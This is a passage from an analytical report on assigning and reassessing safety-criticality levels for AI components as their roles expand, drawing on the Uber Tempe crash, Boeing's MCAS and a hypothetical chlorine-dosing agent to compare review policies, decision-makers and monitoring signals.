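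Each safety-relevant change calls for an impact analysis. A minor change may need only a few repeated tests, while a change to the robot's body, physical authority, core behaviour or exposure to hazards may require a new evaluation of the whole system. Suppose a warehouse robot is at T3 for moving boxes, and its owner fits a blade so that it can open them. The T3 claim would not cover the blade. Letting the robot work without a person's approval would also need an impact analysis because it would change the rules on authority, as would raising its force limit, which would change its physical authority. The list of safety-relevant changes does not include a supervisor gradually ceasing to pay attention.

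Yang, Chen and colleagues also warn against accepting an update just because average performance improves. They propose measuring the safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose a robot completes 950 of 1,000 trials, 10 of them with such a violation. After an update, it completes 980 of 1,000, 50 of them with a violation. Its completion rate rises from 95 to 98 per cent, but its safe-success rate falls from 94 to 93 per cent. This measure counts a scratch the same as a crushed hand, so assessors must report severity separately.

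A SIL is the assurance that a job needs, while a T level is the assurance that a robot already has. Someone still has to assess the hazards in a hospital ward to decide whether T3 is enough there. The proposal leaves this to future profiles for each field, which would set numerical thresholds, required safeguards and conditions for reassessment or downgrading. Its examples are illustrations, and it reports no trial in which assessors graded real robots with the scale.

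### Giving a general model an operating domain

An older proposal, Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), starts from the hazards of a particular use. It extends the operational design domain from self-driving cars to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that assessing a general model for every conceivable task is intractable, and points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not a "generic" vehicle. A developer or customer should therefore assess the risks of each intended use separately.

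Khlaaf describes a use under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at risk. Assessors look for hazards under each heading and in combinations of headings. They grade each hazard by severity and probability, using tables adapted from MIL-STD-882E, then add safeguards and regrade it until the remaining risk is acceptable.

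Deciding the component's use first greatly reduces the work. Khlaaf's basic list has 17 fields of application, eight broad kinds of people and seven kinds of asset, which gives 952 combinations before counting its other two headings. A single field has 56. The list also divides the "human in the loop" into nine possible roles, from correcting errors to being a "warm body", so an assessor who has to choose one cannot simply write that a person is involved.

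Moving the water company's agent from office paperwork to chlorine dosing would put it in a new field of application, so it would need a new assessment. Extra permissions within the same field are easier to miss. If the company had assessed the agent for reading plant logs and later let it set the dose, the agent would gain a physical route to harm. An assessor who went through the headings again would find that route, but Khlaaf, unlike Yang, Chen and colleagues, does not list events that should prompt a reassessment.

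The method also needs probabilities that engineers may not have. Khlaaf says that estimating them for AI is an open problem and leaves it outside her paper. She illustrates the method with three hazards, including a skin-cancer classifier that performs poorly on darker skin, but does not test the method on a working system. So neither proposal comes with evidence that different assessors would reach the same rating, or that using it prevents accidents.

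### Capability thresholds and use-based levels

In their own safety frameworks, AI developers mostly assess what a model can do, regardless of the job a customer gives it. The September 2025 version of DeepMind's framework, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, sets "critical capability levels" for three kinds of risk: misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). DeepMind releases a model externally only after assessing it against these levels and judging the result acceptable. The thresholds for misalignment are exploratory.

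DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below the critical level. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. A planned release or the testing schedule therefore prompts a new assessment. On this account, a customer connecting an existing model to a chlorine pump would not prompt one.

| Change | Capability threshold | Use-based level |
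|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a much more capable model for the same job | May require a new assessment | Stays the same, but the evidence needs checking |
| The same model gains control of the chlorine pump | Does not respond | Probably rises |
| The company removes an independent chlorine alarm | Does not respond | May rise |
| A new model could help someone make a weapon | The model may cross it | Does not respond if the model's assigned job is harmless |

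Capability thresholds suit dangers that a model poses wherever it is deployed. A water company cannot test whether the agent that reads its logs could help someone make a weapon, and should not have to. The developer can run that test once, before release, without knowing who the customers are.

But thresholds of this kind are a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind's framework does not cover such mistakes. DeepMind has written elsewhere that a self-driving car crash would not count as "severe harm", because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes too, but a carmaker would give a potentially fatal failure the highest severity class. MCAS had no dangerous capabilities in the developers' sense, but its errors were fatal because of what it controlled. So a model well below every capability threshold can still need the strictest criticality level.

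### Official advice on industrial control

Governments have begun to address AI's growing authority over machinery. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them.

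The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI standing access to that network. This would make an increase in the AI's authority easier to see. A water company that followed this advice could let its agent read the logs, but it would have to build a new connection before the agent could set a dose, and engineers could review that connection first.

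The agencies also tell operators to expand their functional safety procedures to cover the AI's possible failures and ways to bypass or replace it. This comes close to requiring a first hazard assessment. In the water plant, engineers would have to treat a wrong dose from the agent as a new cause of overdosing, which could raise the SIL of the system that shuts off the pump. But the guidance is voluntary and does not set criticality levels or a procedure for re-rating.

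The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, deals with agents in ordinary computer systems. In one scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments.

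The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and preventing them from moving into riskier work or changing their own privileges. Organisations should increase access and autonomy in phases, and evaluate agents continuously to decide when to expand or reduce their scope. They should also test agents with different tools and levels of autonomy, since results from an agent that can only read files are weak evidence of how one that can run code will behave.

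This is security advice, so it deals mainly with what an agent has permission to do, but a fully authorised agent can still choose a dangerous chlorine dose. An organisation also has to decide which tasks are low-risk, and it needs a hazard assessment to decide this where physical harm is possible.

*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a record that could supply the missing starting point. Before connecting an agent to live systems, its owner would write down its autonomy, tools, credentials, approval rules and ability to act externally. Reviewers could then compare these entries between releases. For the water company's agent, the record would show a change from reading logs to controlling a pump, but not whether operators had stopped checking the doses, because it contains only the authority that the owner declares.

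### Who can assign the first level

The developer knows most about how the model was trained and how it tends to fail, but usually can't assign a level because it doesn't know what the model will control. The developer can still state which uses it has no evidence for, share its test results and warn customers before it replaces the model. CISA and its partners advise operators to require that vendors disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

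The integrator, the company or team that connects the model to other equipment, is usually best placed to propose the first level. It decides which pump the agent can reach, how far the agent can change the dose, and what can stop the agent. It is also involved when a general-purpose model first gets a definite function, and a hazard assessment isn't possible before then. Similarly, under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives a system a new high-risk purpose takes on the responsibilities of its provider.

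The operator should confirm the level before the connection goes live, because the operator knows who drinks the water, how many staff work at night and whether the alarms are reliable. An integrator who wants to finish a contract also has a reason to rate the hazard too low. The operator should then keep the assessment, since the integrator may have left by the time the agent's role grows again.

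Sometimes one organisation has more than one of these roles. If the water company's own engineers connect the agent to the pump, they are the integrator and must make the first assessment, preferably with an independent reviewer. When DeepMind uses its own model internally, it is the developer, integrator and operator, so it could assign a level before that use begins without waiting for a customer.

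## Should every expansion of role trigger a review, and who would notice it?

The owner of a component needs a rule for when to reassess its safety-criticality level. Uber's self-driving car project shows what can happen without one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated how one of the company's test cars, a Volvo, hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Until the previous autumn, two employees had ridden in each car, one watching the road and the other noting unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars, and described this as an operational decision. The company also kept the Volvo's built-in emergency braking switched off while its own software drove.

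The operator in the Tempe crash looked down for nearly a third of the trip while her phone streamed a video. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start responding. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. A second employee might have noticed the pedestrian or the phone, though nobody can be sure this would have prevented the crash, since that person's main job was taking notes. Removing the second employee was only a staffing decision, but it gave the driving software more authority.

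### What a review has to include

A review can mean repeating the hazard assessment or redoing the assurance work, such as tests and independent checks. People arguing about automatic review often confuse the two, although they require very different amounts of work. A few engineers could have worked out in a few days what would happen if the only operator in an Uber test car looked away, but producing new evidence about the driving software could have taken months.

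Suppose the water company makes 60 changes a year to its chlorine-dosing agent or to how staff use it. Repeating the hazard assessment takes two person-days each time, or 120 a year. Redoing the assurance work takes 150 person-days each time, or 9,000 a year if the company does it for every change. If only three changes need it, the assurance work takes 450 person-days a year, bringing the total with hazard assessments to 570. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* supports this selective approach.

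Hazard assessments can take a lot of work, though. To find out how quickly pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction, Boeing would have needed simulator sessions that included the other alarms.

### Five policies

The most cautious policy is to review every change. Aviation and the process industry come close to this for planned modifications, which begin with an impact analysis. The EU AI Act also requires a review of some changes of role, and *Update Opacity* (2026) gives a move from "decision support" to "automated decision" as an example. Reviewing every change catches expansions that look too small to matter, but only if the organisation recognises them as changes, which Uber failed to do when it treated its staffing cut as an operational matter. The policy is also burdensome for models that change often. Participants in the MHRA workshop worried that continuous retraining would count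 as constant "significant" changes.

An organisation can avoid much of this work by reviewing a component only when it goes beyond limits agreed in advance, as the FDA's change control plans allow. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents in banks and other financial firms. Each agent's profile would state how independently it works, where it may work, which actions it may take and which controls surround it. The profile would also list changes that make it invalid, such as a new field of use, a more consequential type of action or the removal of a critical control. If Uber had listed the second operator as a critical control, it would have had to carry out a review when it removed that operator.

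This policy depends on people choosing the right limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote permission rules for an agent beforehand, while others approved its actions as they arose. In the initial sample of 94 people, the group with written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach. Safety engineers with more time would probably write better rules, but those rules would still cover only the changes they thought of.

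A company can also rate a component from the start for the most demanding role it can foresee. Bezzecchi and colleagues similarly recommend that manufacturers facing two regulators build learned components to meet whichever requirements are stricter. Planning for future roles this way would give developers good data records and independent tests before they need them. Uber might have kept the Volvo's emergency braking on if it had planned for an operator who did not respond.

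Giving a component a high rating at the start, in case its role grows, wastes work if the role never does. Ordinary aviation software needs much more work at level B than at level D, and a learned component rated B has no accepted route to approval. A high first rating also doesn't cover roles that nobody foresaw, and a general-purpose model has too many possible roles to assess them all.

Regulators can instead cap the role, as EASA and the FAA currently do for learned components in aircraft. Caps are most reliable when software enforces them. Hsu and colleagues suggest enforcing a fixed limit on autonomy this way on platforms where bank employees build their own agents. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, which would make it hard to review every agent closely.

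Capping what a machine can do does not stop people from removing the checks around it. Uber limited its tests to 45 mph but still removed the second operator from the car. Caps also delay useful applications. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests relaxing approval requirements once an agent's performance data show that it is reliable. That is sensible if the data come from conditions like those of the new role, not from a purely advisory role.

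Finally, an organisation can review components at fixed intervals, as the European Cockpit Association and Kapusta and colleagues recommend. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a profile could expire after a set number of days unless its owner renews it. Fixed reviews can catch a gradual loss of attention that nobody has reported, but they can come too late. The Tempe crash happened about five months after Uber removed the second operator, and a yearly review on a random date would have had only a 42 per cent chance of falling within that period.

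None of these policies is enough alone. The best combination is to repeat the hazard assessment whenever someone plans to expand a component's role, catch unplanned growth by reviewing the role on fixed dates and whenever it exceeds agreed limits, and cap the role where developers cannot produce adequate evidence. Whether to redo the assurance work should depend on what the assessment finds.

### Objections to automatic review

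Automatic review can delay changes that make a component safer. The MHRA's workshop report notes that even limited changes may require reassessment under current rules, which could slow improvements or make it harder to maintain performance. For example, if a fault injures one patient a month and an update would halve that rate, a four-month delay means two more injuries on average.

A safety fix can expand a component's role, as when Boeing expanded MCAS to fix poor handling near a stall. It would be safer to exempt a fix from review only if it leaves the component's authority, operating conditions, users and purpose unchanged. If an urgent fix does expand the role, engineers can do a short hazard assessment and release the fix with temporary limits.

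Another objection is that companies will give components low initial ratings if higher ones bring more work. They already have reasons to do this. According to CBS News, a requirement for simulator training on the 737 MAX could have cost Boeing up to $400 million in its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. Automatic review could make a low rating less attractive, because someone would soon re-examine it. It could also encourage companies to describe each expansion as trivial. Reviewers can counter both tactics by asking for testable assumptions, such as "the pilot responds within four seconds", as well as a severity class.

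Reviews can also become a formality. In the permission experiment, participants approved between 40 and 67 per cent of the overreaching actions shown to them, depending on their group. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2 per cent of software practitioners said their attention to agents was limited or had declined over time. These findings come from people supervising agents, but engineers reviewing hazards could tire in the same way after seeing dozens of harmless changes.

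Keeping most reviews short is the best protection. Many participants in the MHRA workshop wanted the response to match the change, ranging from a full reassessment to a targeted review or lighter oversight. An organisation could also test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a change with a known hazard.

The most fundamental objection is that criticality levels may not make learned components safe. Khlaaf argues that software fails because of design mistakes, which methods developed for random hardware failures will not reveal, and that these methods suit learned models even less. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) says more broadly that conventional safety standards have failed to address the characteristics of learned software.

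*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a numerical version of this objection for railways. It says that railways do not use AI in SIL 4 functions partly because the typical accuracy target for AI models is 80 to 99 per cent, whereas SIL 4 allows about one failure in 100,000 years. But accuracy is the share of inputs a model gets right, while a SIL limits dangerous failures of a whole function per hour. The camera system for taxiing aircraft, for example, could miss many single images and still meet its target. The difficulty is converting one measure into the other, a problem that Werling and colleagues also found in the automotive standards.

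These criticisms are good reasons to doubt that a learned component is safe just because its developers have done everything its level requires, but much weaker reasons not to repeat the hazard assessment. Engineers can establish that a wrong chlorine dose could poison people without settling how best to test the agent that sets the dose. Khlaaf's own method also starts from hazards and their severity.

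### Noticing growth that nobody announced

All of this assumes that someone knows the role has grown. If nobody has changed the design, the organisation has to look for signs in how people use the component.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of operating conditions | Longer routes, night-time use or unfamiliar inputs | Conditions that the log does not record |
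| Approval and override rates | Operators who may have stopped checking | Whether approvals are frequent because the model is good or because the operator is careless |
| New connections and permissions | An agent that can now reach a pump or make payments | Staff who copy its output into another system by hand |
| Staffing and maintenance records | A reviewing post that a manager has cut, or a disconnected alarm | People who remain in post but no longer check |
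| Incident and near-miss reports | Harm in a role that nobody assessed | Rare failures, and errors that nobody connects to the component |

Approval rates are especially easy to misread. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its coding agent Claude Code, new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns rather than 5 per cent. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and had not necessarily abandoned oversight.

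On that basis, Anthropic argues against laws that require human approval of every action. However, Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits from lighter rules. An interruption also does not show that the user caught the errors that mattered. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. A water company cannot undo a chlorine dose once people have drunk the water, so approving each dose may be worth the delay.

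Hsu and colleagues would use approval logs to correct an agent's rating. If a person formally approves every important action but the logs show that the approval is consistently reflexive, they would classify the agent as more autonomous, whatever its settings. To estimate *m*, the share of errors that the checker misses, they suggest occasionally inserting a wrong proposal and intercepting it before it takes effect. By the 3/*n* rule, a checker who catches all of 60 planted errors probably misses no more than 5 per cent of similar ones. To support a claim of 1 per cent, the checker would have to catch all of 300. Even then, the model's real errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

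Permissions are easier to check because engineers can compare the written policy with the actual settings. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has read-only access on paper but credentials that let it make changes. Records of earlier versions also help because a reviewer can use them to see several small increases in role together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends keeping dated evidence that reviewers can trace to earlier versions, along with alert thresholds and records of who approved each release.

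A lack of incidents is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that it may reflect limited use, cautious operators, poor reporting or chance. It also recommends deciding in advance what each signal should test, what value requires action, how soon someone must act and who is responsible. Uber had recordings that could have revealed its operators' inattention, but almost nobody watched them. Staff can also stop reading alerts when there are too many.

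### Who should decide

The maker knows the component best, but it may lose money if the component's criticality level rises. Authorising its employees to act for the regulator does not remove this conflict of interest. AirInsight quotes the House committee's finding that a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed in 2013 not to emphasise MCAS as a new function. Four such employees knew about the test pilot's slow response in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

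Operators see changes in everyday use first, but they also benefit from cutting staff or using a component more widely. Uber, which was both maker and operator, had no safety division. Its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management, so the same person was responsible for running the test programme and judging its risks.

An independent assessor gains less from the expansion itself. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between what a firm claims about its agent, what it has tested, and what an outside assessor has tested. Outside tests deserve the most trust, but an assessor who visits once a year may not see how people behave on an ordinary night shift, and may hesitate to upset the client who pays for the work.

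Regulators don't profit from the expansion, and they can compare many organisations. But they rarely see daily use, and they may be too cautious because people blame them more for accidents than for delays. Sometimes they have no suitable rule. Hsu and colleagues note that the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk does not cover generative AI or agents.

Industry can also influence the rules that determine which changes regulators examine. The members of the FAA's Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee came largely from industry. According to the committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), international authorities warned that its earlier definition of a "product level change" could reduce the number of changes classed as significant, and the committee agreed to simplify the definition.

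The operator should start the review and limit the component's use, since it can act soonest. Someone who does not benefit from the expansion should then confirm any decision to leave the level unchanged. Regulators could decide whether to approve expansions that might cause the worst accidents and inspect a sample of the rest. But if an organisation wrongly screens out four of 200 changes, an inspector who checks 30 of the 200 at random has only about a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one of those mistakes.

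### From trigger to outcome

The procedure below combines existing practice with steps that follow from the evidence but that no single standard sets out in full.

| Step | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Open a review when someone proposes a larger role, the component leaves an agreed limit, a signal reaches its threshold or the review date arrives | Standards for planned changes; mostly inference for changes in people's behaviour |
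| 2. Limit use | Return the component to the last role that engineers assessed, or restrict it in another way | Inference |
| 3. Compare | Measure the present role against the last full assessment, counting every change since | Rail and aviation rules for some changes; inference for gradual growth in authority |
| 4. Reassess | Repeat the hazard assessment, using measurements of how well people check the output | Standards for the assessment; inference for measuring the human check |
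| 5. Check the evidence | List what the new role requires and what is missing | DO-178C and NASA's software rules |
| 6. Decide | Keep the level, raise it, add safeguards or withdraw the authority | Standards for the first three; inference from the MCAS redesign for the last |
| 7. Confirm | Have an independent person approve the decision, then record the assumptions and the next review date | Industry guidance for independent approval; inference for the date |

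The temporary limits in step 2 can allow some use to continue. After the Tempe crash, Uber suspended testing on public roads for nine months, then resumed with two operators in each car, live monitoring of their attention and a top speed of 25 mph on a one-mile loop. With the same braking force, a car travelling at 25 mph stops in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph. Engineers must also check that each limit is safe, because stopping a machine suddenly can create a new hazard.

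Suppose the water company's agent sets each chlorine dose after a night operator approves it. The original assessment assumed that the operator would catch nearly every error, but she misses six of 60 errors planted as a test. The company opens a review and temporarily restricts the agent to a narrow range of doses that engineers have already judged safe. Its engineers then repeat the hazard assessment without counting on the operator to catch errors.

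If an independent alarm would stop the pump before anyone was harmed, the engineers can keep the agent's current level, provided the existing evidence covers its present use. If the assessment gives a higher level, the company can raise the agent's level and produce the missing evidence. If it cannot get that evidence, it can install a separate device that blocks dangerous doses, and build that device to the higher level. If it can do none of these, it should withdraw the agent's control of the pump and have a person set the dose.
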